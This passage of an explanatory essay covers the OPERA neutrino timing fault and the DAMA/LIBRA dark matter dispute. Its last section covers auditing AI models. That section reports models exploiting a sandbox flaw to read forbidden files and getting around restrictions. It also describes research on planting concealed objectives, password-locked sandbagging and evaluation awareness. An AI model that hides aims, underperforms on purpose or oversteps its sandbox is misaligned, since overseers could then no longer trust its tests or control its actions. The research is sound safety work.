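Physics World's *Disharmony at OPERA?* (2011) reported that several of OPERA's 30 group leaders had opposed releasing the paper without further tests for systematic errors, and some members declined to sign it. CERN said in its announcement that OPERA was opening the result to "broader scrutiny" because independent measurements were needed before anyone could refute or establish the effect. The OPERA paper offered no theoretical interpretation.

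The team had already looked for a fault by comparing subsets of the data. The size of the early arrival did not differ significantly between day and night, between summer and the other seasons, or between strong and weak proton bursts, and it was the same in all three years. Such comparisons can expose an error that varies, but not one that affects all the data equally, such as a constant delay in a fibre.

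The six-sigma result was also less secure than it sounds. By Cousins's test, and with the figures in OPERA's revised paper of November 2011, a systematic uncertainty about 2.6 nanoseconds larger would have reduced it to five sigma. An increase of that size would hardly have been surprising in a chain with a dozen listed sources of error. But removing the effect altogether would have taken an error of almost 60 nanoseconds, and the largest on the list was 5 nanoseconds.

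### The same answer from shorter pulses

One possible weakness was the method of matching thousands of arrival times to the shape of a long burst. If the protons at the start of a burst had produced more or fewer neutrinos than those at the end, the match would have been slightly off. To test this, from 22 October to 6 November CERN sent bunches of protons only 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so the team could tell which bunch had produced each neutrino.

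The new beam was about 60 times weaker than the usual one, and only 20 neutrinos passed the selection. But each of them now gave its own measurement of the travel time. On average they arrived 62.1 ± 3.7 nanoseconds early, with a smaller statistical error than the 57.8 ± 7.8 nanoseconds from the 15,223 neutrinos in the revised main analysis. OPERA added the test to its paper in November.

The rerun was meant to rule out a mistake in the statistical method, and it did. It could not test the clocks, because the 20 neutrinos were timed with the same fibre and master clock as the others. The two results would have agreed whether the timing chain had a shared fault or the neutrinos really were faster than light. The rerun nevertheless made the claim look stronger, much as the second bump at 750 GeV did in 2015.

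The first evidence against the claim from outside OPERA relied on how neutrinos faster than light should lose energy, rather than on clocks. The theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow argued in the autumn that such neutrinos would give off pairs of electrons and positrons on the way. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, looked for these pairs in the same beam and found none. If Cohen and Glashow were right, the neutrinos could not have exceeded the speed of light by more than 2.5 parts in 100 million, about a thousandth of OPERA's figure. The argument was strong, but a physicist willing to give up the speed of light as a limit might also doubt a calculation based on conventional theory. The argument also didn't show where OPERA's error might be.

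### A loose connector and a fast clock

In December 2011 OPERA's members measured the fibre again and found that the time signal was taking about 73 nanoseconds longer to reach the master clock than they had allowed for. The cause was a badly seated connector between the fibre and the master clock, which let through too little light. The converter that turned the light into an electrical signal responded only when that signal reached a certain level. In dim light the signal rose more slowly, so the pulse registered late. This put the master clock 73 nanoseconds behind, which made every neutrino seem to arrive that much too early.

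The list of systematic errors had allowed 1 nanosecond for the fibre. That was a fair estimate of the error in the team's 2006 measurement of the delay, but it did not account for how much the delay could change afterwards.

The second fault was in the master clock's oscillator, which ran fast by 124 nanoseconds per second. The electronics reset their count every 0.6 seconds, so the error grew to about 74 nanoseconds by the end of each cycle. The fast clock recorded arrival times that were too late, which made the neutrinos seem slower and hid part of the effect of the loose connector.

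On 23 February 2012 CERN confirmed that OPERA had found two possible faults. Physics World's *Doubts grow over superluminal-neutrino result* explained that one could have made the neutrinos seem too fast and the other too slow. Nobody yet knew how much each had affected the three years of measurements. The team had also shown only that the connector was loose in the winter of 2011. If it had come loose in November, for example, it could not explain why neutrinos had seemed too fast in 2009. OPERA planned to time a new beam in May, but this would not show when the fault had begun.

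### Muons that dated the fault

The missing date came from the Large Volume Detector (LVD), about 160 metres from OPERA at Gran Sasso. LVD is a thousand-tonne array of tanks that has been used since 1992 to look for neutrinos from collapsing stars. Like OPERA, it records muons from cosmic rays. Most of these come from above, but towards the town of Teramo the mountain is thin enough for some energetic muons to get through almost horizontally. About 100 a year pass through OPERA and then LVD.

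A muon of this kind lets physicists compare the two clocks, because it always takes about 540 nanoseconds to fly from one detector to the other. If the measured time difference changes, one of the clocks has shifted. The comparison does not involve CERN, the neutrino beam, the satellite link to CERN or the 730-kilometre survey.

LVD and OPERA exchanged their records from 2007 to 2012, and Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, found 306 usable muons. Each one could date the difference between the clocks only to about 50 nanoseconds, but the averages were accurate enough:

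| Period | Muons | Average time difference (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2007 | 18 | 577 ± 10 |
| January–April 2008 | 14 | 584 ± 20 |
| May–August 2008 | 23 | 628 ± 11 |
| September–December 2008 | 25 | 669 ± 11 |
| June–November 2009 | 47 | 669 ± 9 |
| 2010 | 63 | 670 ± 8 |
| 2011 | 107 | 667 ± 5 |
| January–March 2012 | 9 | 567 ± 16 |

Agafonova and colleagues put the first three periods and the last one into one group and the rest into another. The averages were 595 and 668 nanoseconds. The difference of 73 ± 9 nanoseconds was significant at eight sigma and matched the delay that OPERA had measured in its fibre. They concluded that OPERA's timing had been wrong from August 2008 to December 2011. All the neutrinos in the speed measurement had arrived during that period. The atomic clock that confirmed the fibre's delay was taken underground four months before the period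 began.

The exact match with 73 nanoseconds depends partly on how the periods are grouped. The value for May to August 2008 lies halfway between the old level and the new one, as it would if the connector had worked loose during those months. Without that period, the difference is about 91 nanoseconds, roughly two sigma from 73. The size of the shift is therefore less certain than the published error suggests, but the shift and the return to the old level in 2012 are both clear.

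The records alone could not have shown which detector had shifted. LVD's three sections have separate clocks, which had stayed synchronized throughout. A change affecting all three was still possible, but by then OPERA had found a fault of the right size in its own equipment. The muon data also revealed the fast oscillator. Muons arrived at random times in the 0.6-second cycle, and the error was larger for those that arrived later. It grew by 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second, compared with 124 nanoseconds per second when measured directly.

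### Seven neutrinos in ICARUS

ICARUS had also taken data during the short-pulse run in the autumn. Its detector held 760 tonnes of liquid argon, in which a charged particle leaves a flash of light and a track of electrons. Because of an error in the advance signal for incoming neutrinos, it lost the first few days of data and recorded only seven neutrinos, between 31 October and 4 November. Three interacted inside the detector. The other four interacted in the rock in front of it and produced muons that passed through the detector.

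In March 2012, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* that the neutrinos had arrived 0.3 nanoseconds before light would have, with a statistical error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.0 nanoseconds. OPERA had measured neutrinos from the same pulses arriving 62 nanoseconds early.

ICARUS was far from a fully independent experiment. It shared several parts of the measurement with OPERA:

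- **The timing at CERN.** Both used the same proton monitor, the same recorder and the same corrections for delays there.
- **The satellite link.** OPERA and CERN had installed the precise receivers, and the laboratory made them available to the other experiments.
- **The surface clock at Gran Sasso.** It supplied the time signal for both.
- **The survey.** ICARUS started from OPERA's distance and added a measurement of its own position, 55.7 metres closer to CERN.

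Two specialists from CERN, Pablo Alvarez Sanchez and Javier Serrano, signed both papers. But ICARUS had its own detector, electronics and analysis, and its own fibre from the surface, about 8 kilometres long. Its team measured the fibre's delay in December 2011, a few weeks after the seven neutrinos arrived. OPERA had used nearly the same method in 2006, years before they arrived.

Because ICARUS disagreed with OPERA, the parts they shared helped narrow down the cause. An error in any shared part, such as the satellite link or the survey, would have shifted both results alike, so the disagreement had to come from something only one experiment used. If ICARUS had also found the neutrinos 60 nanoseconds early, that would have proved little about their speed, because a shared error could have caused both results. If all the errors were independent, OPERA's 57.8 nanoseconds and ICARUS's 0.3 would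 be about four sigma apart. The true disagreement is stronger, because shared errors cancel when one result is subtracted from the other.

OPERA's own members found the connector and oscillator faults between December and February, and CERN announced both before ICARUS published its timing. People often wrongly credit the discovery to other laboratories repeating the measurement. LVD's records then showed how long the fault had lasted. ICARUS showed that neutrinos in the same beam were not early, so OPERA's claim was false whatever the cause. That result could not have identified the connector as the cause, though it would have directed the search to the equipment that OPERA did not share with ICARUS.

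ICARUS would have been weaker evidence on its own, because it measured only seven neutrinos and got the answer that nearly every physicist expected. Its team also published after CERN had announced the faults, so the team already had good reason to believe that OPERA was wrong.

### The corrected result

OPERA published its final analysis in July 2012. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light. The net correction was 51 nanoseconds. If the connector accounts for 73 nanoseconds in one direction, the oscillator and any smaller changes account for about 22 in the other. The team also timed the neutrinos from the short-pulse run with a second set of sensors in the detector, and got −0.8 ± 3.5 nanoseconds.

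This correction was open to doubt because the team made it when everybody knew what the answer should be, so a new measurement with repaired equipment was worth having. CERN supplied a better beam of short pulses from 10 to 24 May 2012, and *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) describes what had changed. A monitoring system tracked the fibre's delay and the frequency of the master clock throughout the run. A faster converter replaced the one that had responded late to dim light. The team used two separate sets of sensors in the detector and analysed the data in four ways.

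| Measurement | Neutrinos | Early by, as first published (nanoseconds) | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA, long bursts, 2009–2011 | 15,223 | 57.8 ± 7.8 | 6.5 ± 7.4 |
| OPERA, short pulses, autumn 2011 | 20 | 62.1 ± 3.7 | −1.9 ± 3.7 |
| ICARUS, the same short pulses | 7 | 0.3 ± 4.9 | – |
| OPERA, short pulses, May 2012 | 104 recorded | 0.6 ± 0.4 | – |

The table gives only statistical errors. The systematic error in May 2012 was 3 nanoseconds, about a third of its earlier value.

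Three other experiments at Gran Sasso timed neutrinos in the same two weeks: ICARUS, LVD and Borexino, a detector built to study neutrinos from the Sun. All three measured speeds that matched the speed of light within their errors. CERN announced their results together with OPERA's in June. The four detectors shared a beam and common timing at CERN, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate experiments would be. But a shared fault could have hidden a real effect only by cancelling it almost exactly, which is much less likely than a fault creating a false one.

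### The resignations, and whether OPERA published too early

On 28 March 2012 teams from the Gran Sasso experiments met to discuss the neutrino measurements, and LVD's muon study was among the results. Two days later OPERA's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned. A vote of no confidence in them by OPERA's group leaders had narrowly failed.

The argument for publishing was that OPERA's members had looked for a fault and found none. Sergio Bertolucci, CERN's research director, defended them in *Can Neutrinos Travel Faster Than Light?* (2011). He said that when an experiment gets an unbelievable result and can't find a cause in its own measurement, inviting scrutiny is normal and "good scientific practice". In response, CERN set up the short-pulse beam within a month. ICARUS, which had not planned to time neutrinos, did so because of OPERA's result.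 In the United States, the MINOS team made plans to improve its own measurement, according to CERN Courier.

Publishing quietly was not really possible, though. Physics Today's *National newspapers react to claim that neutrinos move faster than light* (2011) noted that the New York Times and the Washington Post both carried the story in the next day's editions. It also drew attention to the caution in the last paragraph of the OPERA paper, a paragraph most newspaper readers would never see.

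Antonino Zichichi, a founder of the Gran Sasso laboratory and a member of LVD, took the opposite view at the March meeting. In *Time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012), he argued that an experimenter whose result fails loses his reputation, while a theorist whose model fails loses nothing. For an experimenter, he said, "the more the result is interesting, the more we must be careful", even in talking to colleagues, who may not keep a secret. He gave the example of LVD, whose members first noticed the horizontal muons in 1997 while looking towards the centre of the Galaxy. They could have announced a signal from there, but they kept checking and found that the mountain was thin on that side.

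Zichichi was not a neutral judge, since his own experiment had just helped to discredit OPERA's result. His comparison is also a little unfair to OPERA, whose members had spent months on calibration and presented their result as an anomaly rather than a discovery. But the dissenting group leaders had asked for more tests before publication, and two available tests would have exposed the fault. OPERA could have measured the fibre again, which later took its staff a few weeks, or compared its muon records with LVD's. By the end of 2010 the two detectors had recorded 190 of the 306 muons, 55 from before September 2008 and 135 from after it, and the averages for the two periods differed by about 70 nanoseconds.

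Before September 2011, nobody had particular reason to suspect the fibre over the other links in the chain, so these tests look more obvious now than they did then. The early announcement prompted the outside measurements that refuted the claim, but nobody outside OPERA had access to the connector.

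## DAMA/LIBRA: a claim that took more than twenty years to test

Physicists could refute OPERA's claim within months partly because ICARUS was already in the same beam. In 1997 the DAMA collaboration, also at Gran Sasso, reported that the signal from its sodium iodide crystals rose and fell once a year, a pattern it attributes to dark matter. Outsiders could not test this claim properly for more than twenty years.

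### Ten extra flashes a day

Dark matter makes up about 27% of the matter and energy in the universe, and astronomers know of it only through its gravity. Many physicists suspect that it consists of weakly interacting massive particles, or WIMPs, which form a cloud around the Galaxy. If so, the Solar System is moving through the cloud, and a WIMP should occasionally hit an atomic nucleus on Earth. The Earth's motion around the Sun adds to the Sun's motion through the cloud in early June and subtracts from it in early December. A detector should therefore record slightly more hits in June than in December.

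DAMA's crystals give off a flash of light when a particle deposits energy in them. The first experiment, DAMA/NaI, used about 100 kg of crystals from 1995 to 2002. Its successor, DAMA/LIBRA, used about 250 kg from 2003 to 2024. The yearly cycle appears only in faint flashes, with energies below about 6 keV (thousands of electronvolts). *The SABRE South Technical Design Report Executive Summary* (2024) gives DAMA's rate between 2 and 6 keV as about 0.8 counts a day per kilogram per keV, or roughly 800 flashes a day across the 250 kg. The yearly cycle raises that total by about ten in early June and lowers it by about ten in December.

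Bernabei, Belli and colleagues (2022), in *Dark Matter*, put the significance at 13.7 sigma over 22 yearly cycles, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But an ordinary seasonal influence on the equipment would also repeat every year.

The DAMA team looked for such an influence in temperature, radon, electronic noise, calibration, neutrons and cosmic-ray muons, and concluded that none was large enough. As a control, the team also checked events in which several crystals flashed together, which other particles often cause but a WIMP almost never would. Those events showed no yearly cycle. This is good evidence against many kinds of disturbance, but DAMA's members made all these checks on their own data.

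### Why null results elsewhere left a loophole

Detectors made of xenon, germanium and argon have found no dark matter. Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, who all belong to collaborations that set out to test DAMA, give the most complete account of the dispute in *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (2026). They report that xenon detectors are now more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA's, and that several experiments rule out standard WIMPs as the cause of its signal.

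To compare xenon with sodium iodide, however, physicists have to assume how heavy the particles are, how fast they move and how they interact with each kind of nucleus. Theorists can often make both results fit by changing these assumptions. For example, a light particle passes on its energy more easily to a sodium nucleus than to a much heavier xenon nucleus. In 2007, a Korean experiment called KIMS, which used caesium iodide crystals, ruled out some of these explanations. It excluded WIMPs heavier than 20 GeV that scatter from iodine, but provided little information about scattering from sodium.

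DAMA's own data were also hard to reconcile with the simplest theory. In 2010 the team began replacing its light sensors, which lowered the energy threshold from 2 to 1 keV. Below 2 keV, the yearly cycle should have grown sharply for WIMPs of about 10 GeV and shrunk for those of about 100 GeV. It grew smoothly instead. DAMA's members answered that the result could still fit the theory, given uncertainties about the dark matter cloud and the detector. According to *DAMA/LIBRA and dark matter* (2025), the claim survived because dark matter might have "some inscrutable affinity towards sodium or iodine".

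Physicists could avoid most of these assumptions by repeating the experiment with the same material. Dark matter should produce the same cycle in sodium iodide anywhere on Earth.

### Growing the crystals

The obstacle was radioactive contamination inside the crystals, mainly potassium-40 and lead-210, which causes flashes of its own. A rough formula shows how much this matters. The uncertainty on the size of a yearly cycle is about

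σ = √(2*B* / (*X* × Δ*E*))

where *B* is the background rate, *X* is the mass of crystal multiplied by the running time, and Δ*E* is the width of the energy range. A background four times as high therefore means running four times as long, or with four times the mass, for the same precision.

DAMA had developed its crystals with the manufacturer Crismatec/Saint-Gobain, using specially purified powders, and other groups struggled to match them. From 1997 to 2000, a British experiment, NAIAD, had trouble with spurious flashes caused by radon contamination on the crystal surfaces. Its later 55 kg array had a threshold of 4 keV, so it missed half of the 2–6 keV range. In December 2010 the DM-Ice team lowered 17 kg of crystals donated by NAIAD into the ice at the South Pole, but the crystals were too few and too contaminated to test DAMA's claim.

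The company Alpha Spectra began making crystals for the Spanish experiment ANAIS in 2012 and also supplied COSINE-100 in Korea. These crystals still contained at least 20 times as much lead-210 as DAMA's. The Japanese project PICOLON only recently matched DAMA's purity, in a 1.34 kg crystal, and the COSINE collaboration has grown crystals of similar quality for its next detector.

The tests went ahead without waiting for such crystals, because DAMA's signal is large enough to show up above a higher background, but they had to run longer. ANAIS had a background of about 3.2 counts a day per kilogram per keV, four times DAMA's. By the formula, with crystals as clean as DAMA's it could have reached the same sensitivity in a year and a half instead of six years.

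### ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100

COSINE-100 ran at the Yangyang underground laboratory in South Korea from October 2016 to March 2023. Its analysts used 61.3 kg of its 106 kg of crystals, leaving out three crystals that gave too little light or too much noise. ANAIS-112 ran nine crystals, 112.5 kg in all, at the Canfranc laboratory in Spain from August 2017 to January 2026.

The early results were inconclusive. With 1.7 years of data, *Search for a Dark Matter-Induced Annual Modulation Signal in NaI(Tl)* (2019) reported a yearly cycle with an amplitude of 8.3 ± 6.8 counts per day per tonne per keV, consistent with both DAMA's value of 9.5 and zero. With three years of data, the ANAIS team's results disagreed with DAMA's at nearly three sigma, according to *ANAIS-112 three years data* (2024).

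The analyses of about six years of data were much stronger (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2024, *COSINE-100 Full Dataset Challenges the Annual Modulation Signal of DAMA/LIBRA*; Amaré, Apilluelo and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a robust model-independent test of the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal*). The two teams then pooled their results (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2025, *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*). The table gives the size of the yearly cycle in counts per day per tonne per keV.

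| | Mass × time (kg·years) | Cycle, 1–6 keV | Cycle, 2–6 keV | Conflict with DAMA (sigma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMA | 1,126 and 2,462 | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 | – |
| ANAIS-112 | 626 | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 | 4.0 and 3.5 |
| COSINE-100 | 358 | 1.7 ± 2.9 | 5.3 ± 3.1 | 2.8 and 1.5 |
| Both tests combined | 984 | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 | 4.7 and 3.5 |

Where a cell has two figures, they are for the two energy ranges in order. The conflict for COSINE-100 is a simple calculation from the other columns. Its team reported a stronger conflict, 3.57 sigma, between 1 and 3 keV, where DAMA's cycle is largest. Between 2 and 6 keV, COSINE-100 on its own hardly contradicts DAMA, so the combined result for that range comes mostly from ANAIS.

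None of these figures reaches five sigma, but that matters less than it would in a search for a new particle, because the two teams tested for a cycle of known size, period and peak date. ANAIS has finished running and should have enough data for about five sigma, but its latest published analysis covers only the first six years.

A null result also depends on whether the analysis would have found the signal. Both teams checked this by adding DAMA's cycle to simulated data, much as D0 had done with CDF's bump. The ANAIS team simulated 20,000 experiments and, on average, recovered the cycle at its correct size. It also calculated that the share of real flashes its selection kept would have to vary by about 5% to have a real chance of hiding the cycle. The measured variation was about 0.3%. The COSINE-100 team tested its fitting program on simulated signals of many sizes before it looked at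 how the full data changed with time.

But ANAIS and COSINE-100 are less independent than their locations suggest. They have similar designs, and the same company grew their crystals from similar powder. If those crystals respond weakly to dark matter, both experiments would miss it.

### DAMA's replies

In 2022, before the six-year results, Bernabei and her co-authors objected that their crystals were not "the same" as COSINE-100's. They were grown from different powders by a different process, had spent decades underground, and responded differently to nuclear recoils.

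The last point is the most serious. A nucleus that recoils through a crystal produces less light than an electron of the same energy, and physicists call the ratio the quenching factor. DAMA's team measured it in 1996 as 0.30 for sodium and 0.09 for iodine. Later measurements on other crystals have mostly given lower values. A sodium nucleus recoiling with 10 keV would then look like

- a 3 keV flash in DAMA's crystals
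- a flash of about 2.1 keV in those of ANAIS
- a flash of about 1.3 keV in those of COSINE-100

If these figures are right, recoils that DAMA records between 2 and 6 keV would appear between 1.3 and 4.0 keV in ANAIS and between about 0.9 and 3.1 keV in COSINE-100. Comparing the experiments at the same recorded energy would then mean comparing recoils of different actual energies.

Both teams repeated their analysis with the matched ranges. ANAIS again found no cycle (0.0 ± 2.3) and contradicted DAMA at 4.2 sigma. COSINE-100 contradicted it at about 3.2 sigma if the particles hit sodium, and at 2.8 sigma if they hit iodine. The null results therefore conflict with DAMA's claim whether or not the crystals respond alike.

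It still casts some doubt on the exact numbers. The ANAIS comparison assumes the same quenching factor at every energy, but most recent measurements suggest that it falls at low energies. Part of the signal DAMA sees between 1 and 2 keV would also fall below ANAIS's threshold. The ANAIS team has tested its own crystals with the type of neutron source that DAMA used and still got lower quenching factors than DAMA did. So either DAMA's crystals are unusual or the 1996 measurement was inaccurate, and Amaré and colleagues say that DAMA's crystals need to be measured more accurately.

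Bernabei has also co-written a paper with theorists who propose a different kind of dark matter, which Naked Science describes in *Темные атомы* ("Dark atoms"). Heavy charged particles bound to helium nuclei would slow down in the Earth's rock, and sodium nuclei would capture them and release a gamma ray. Heavy nuclei such as xenon would not capture them, which would explain the null results in xenon detectors. But ANAIS and COSINE-100 also contain sodium, and the quenching factor would not explain their disagreement with DAMA/LIBRA, because gamma rays pass their energy to electrons. The theory would need some further reason for the effect to appear only at Gran Sasso.

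*Hunting dark matter* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the results are "very difficult to reconcile" with a dark matter explanation of DAMA's signal without significant tuning.

### What outsiders could not get at

The two tests give strong evidence that dark matter does not cause the yearly cycle, but nobody knows what does. DAMA's critics have suspected several causes but could not check them without DAMA's data. CDF's W mass is also still unexplained.

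One possible cause of DAMA's yearly signal is the way its analysts remove the background. They subtract the average rate from each yearly set of data, so a slowly drifting background leaves a sawtooth pattern that looks like a yearly cycle. Adhikari, Yu and Lee (2022), in *An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method*, applied a similar procedure to COSINE-100's data and produced a significant cycle, but it peaked at almost the opposite time of year from DAMA's.

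Only a rising background could imitate the signal, because each of DAMA's yearly sets begins before December and ends after June. A falling background, which radioactive decay produces, would make the winter rate look high. Bernabei and colleagues answered that their noise is stable and that any drift is too small to matter, and Martinez and colleagues agree that a steadily rising background is hard to explain physically. DAMA is probably right on this point, but outsiders cannot confirm it because the collaboration has not released the data needed to repeat its analysis.

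ANAIS and COSINE-100 have put their processed data online. Before that, the ANAIS team gave its first results to outside physicists, who published *An independent search for annual modulation and its significance in ANAIS-112 data* (2019). If DAMA had shared its data in this way, outsiders could have tested its event selection, background drift and calibration many years before anyone had grown 100 kg of suitable crystals. This would not have settled DAMA's claim, since any fault in the measurements would carry over to the reanalysis.

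Access to a single DAMA crystal would have helped physicists determine its quenching factor. Physicists have used neutron beams to measure it in other sodium iodide crystals since at least 2013. Without such a measurement for a DAMA crystal, the ANAIS and COSINE-100 teams had to analyse their data under several assumptions about its value.

That may now change. Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics has custody of the DAMA/LIBRA crystals, which are still at Gran Sasso, and Martinez and colleagues report efforts to test them independently. They want to check the crystals' purity, quenching factor, energy calibration and response to changes in the laboratory's environment.

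Another collaboration, SABRE, plans sodium iodide detectors at Gran Sasso and in a gold mine in Australia. A cycle caused by dark matter would peak in June at both sites, while one that follows the local seasons would peak about six months apart at the two sites. Neither detector would reproduce a cycle caused by the way DAMA's equipment was running. DAMA stopped in 2024, and its unreleased data may be the only record of such a cause.

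## Planting hidden faults in AI models to test the auditors

The null results of ANAIS and COSINE-100 count as evidence against DAMA because both teams showed, on simulated data, that they would have found its yearly cycle. AI developers need a similar demonstration. In most of their safety claims, they report that somebody looked for a dangerous ability or tendency in a model and did not find one. That result means little unless we know how often the search would miss one that was there. One way to measure this is to train a hidden fault into a model and ask other people to find it.

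### What a safety claim asserts

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write, program and operate other software. Its developer usually publishes a system card with it, which reports the tests and safety claims for that model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and in the model's *System Card* (2026) the company judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. A misaligned model acts on aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its users or undermining safety tests.

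The argument behind this judgement is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August. One step in the argument is that severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that affects the model in every kind of situation, is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four reasons:

- Its experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Its experience with adversarially designed training, in which researchers try to produce misalignment, makes it somewhat unlikely.
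- The training these particular models went through is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment, a set of tests for misaligned behaviour, makes it unlikely.

No single reason is as strong as the conclusion, but several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they would not all fail together. Anthropic notes that they could if evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is more common than the company believes. If models behave well whenever they recognize a test, both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new one are too reassuring. Physicists never had this problem, because protons collide the same way whether or not anyone is checking the detector.

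The main part of the alignment assessment is an automated audit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new model got the best scores of any so far, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts the size of the audit at roughly 2,000 scenarios. The method is set out in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that came out three weeks earlier:

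1. Staff prepared about 2,100 short descriptions of situations, most of them written by hand. Some give the model a chance to misbehave, some involve a user with harmful plans, and others are routine.
2. A second AI model, the investigator, acts out each situation with the model under test. It can write the model's instructions, play the user, invent the results of software tools, or go back and try a different approach.
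3. A third model, the judge, reads the record and scores it on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

This came to about 4,100 sessions for each model tested. Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5 and a variant without safeguards as investigators, and Mythos 5 again as the judge. Its staff also read hundreds of transcripts.

Anthropic separately monitored how its employees used the model at work. It found rare cases in which the model got around a restriction to finish a task for the user, but no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had reported much the same.

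METR (2026), an outside research organization that evaluates AI models, also tested Opus 5.5. It examined how far the model could speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

### Why a miss is the error to fear

The Higgs teams and OPERA both claimed to have found something, so the risk was a false alarm. A claim that a model has no hidden misalignment can fail in the opposite way, because the audit may have missed a fault that is there. A high sigma value does not protect against this, so the useful figure is the audit's miss rate.

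Anthropic's internal tests miss some things. In July 2026 the company rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low. By September it had raised the rating for its models to low, citing "increased uncertainty" after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal evaluations missed these incidents and external evaluators caught them. It adds that its arguments probably still supported the rating of very low. That is a fair reading of the arguments, but they depend on the internal tests, and the incidents are evidence that those tests can miss misbehavior.

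In a milder case, an outside partner was testing Fable 5.1 when the model used a flaw in the partner's sandbox (the closed-off computer on which a test runs) to read files it should not have had access to. This happened once in thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test. That evidence had gone unnoticed, like the forgotten fake signal in LIGO's data from June 2007.

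Rare behaviour is hard to catch in an audit. If a model does something harmful in one session in 1,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions has a 98% chance of catching it at least once. If it does so in one session in 10,000, the chance falls to 34%. These figures assume that the sessions are independent and that the judge recognizes the behaviour every time. Anthropic concedes that for some behaviours no feasible number of investigations would be enough, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. Monitoring real use covers more responses. The company reports behaviour that occurred a few times, yet in fewer than one response in 100,000, so its monitor must have covered at least a few hundred thousand responses. But monitoring can provide this evidence only after people have started using the model.

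### Four teams and a secret objective

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden fault in an AI model and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known example in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They chose a fault that could plausibly arise by accident. Developers train language models partly with a reward model, a second program that scores the answers, and the training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. Reward models have flaws, and a language model could learn to exploit those flaws instead of giving good answers.

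To produce this fault, the researchers trained the model on documents they had written, which described about 50 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these flaws. The model also exploited the few they had left out of this training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. They also trained it not to reveal this aim when questioned.

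Four teams examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the secret objective. Those three searched the training data, tried to provoke behavior that would reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team did not find the objective. It could only send the model messages and read its replies, without access to the training data or the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

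The fourth team probably failed because it lacked access, though with only one such team, nobody can separate the effect of access from skill or luck. The planted fault was also easier to find for teams that could read the training data, because the data contained documents describing it. If a model picked up the same aim by accident, its training data would not contain such a description. The result therefore supports giving auditors access to the training data, but it probably overstates how often they would find a fault that nobody had planted.

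### Models that underperform on purpose

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which describes a harder game about models that deliberately do badly on tests. A red team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to work out which. If a model sandbagged on a test of, say, its ability to help build a weapon, its developer would believe it was safe to release.

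The rules allowed the red team to use password-locking, which means training a model to underperform unless its instructions contain a certain string of text. If the model does much better with the password than without it, the organizers know that it had the ability but was not using it. They need to be certain of what they planted, as LIGO did when it kept a record of every push on its mirrors.

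The red team could also submit benign models, including ones designed to make the blue team suspicious. The March 2025 game had none. Without them, an auditor who calls every model faulty gets a perfect score. The Big Dog exercise had the same weakness.

The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbaggers from the benign models. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model convincingly. Methods that read the models' internal activity were more promising, but the red team could sometimes defeat these too. Training the suspect model briefly on the task worked best, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the sandbaggers to full performance. But this training sometimes improved the benign models as well, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

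This last result is more useful for measuring what a model can do than for detecting whether it has deceived the developer. A developer can train every model this way before testing it, and the scores will be closer to the model's real ability whether or not it was sandbagging.

### Fifty-six faulty models and an automatic auditor

A game with one or five models takes specialists months of work and produces very few results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger, reusable set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a particular country. The behaviours range from obvious to subtle, and none of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly.

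The auditor here is an AI agent, which investigates each model with a set of tools that the researchers can change. It works much like the investigator in Anthropic's audit, so the benchmark can measure the miss rate of something close to the method that companies use. The researchers can also run the agent with and without a tool to see whether the tool helps it find more faults. Physicists compare two search programs this way, using simulated signals, but a game between human teams is too small for such comparisons.

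The most effective tools had other AI models write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. This requires no access to the weights or the training data, yet in March 2025 the team without such access failed. The two results may be compatible, because the March teams were people looking for a single elaborate objective, while the AuditBench agent looks for simpler and sometimes overt behaviours, which are more likely to show up if the auditor asks enough different questions.

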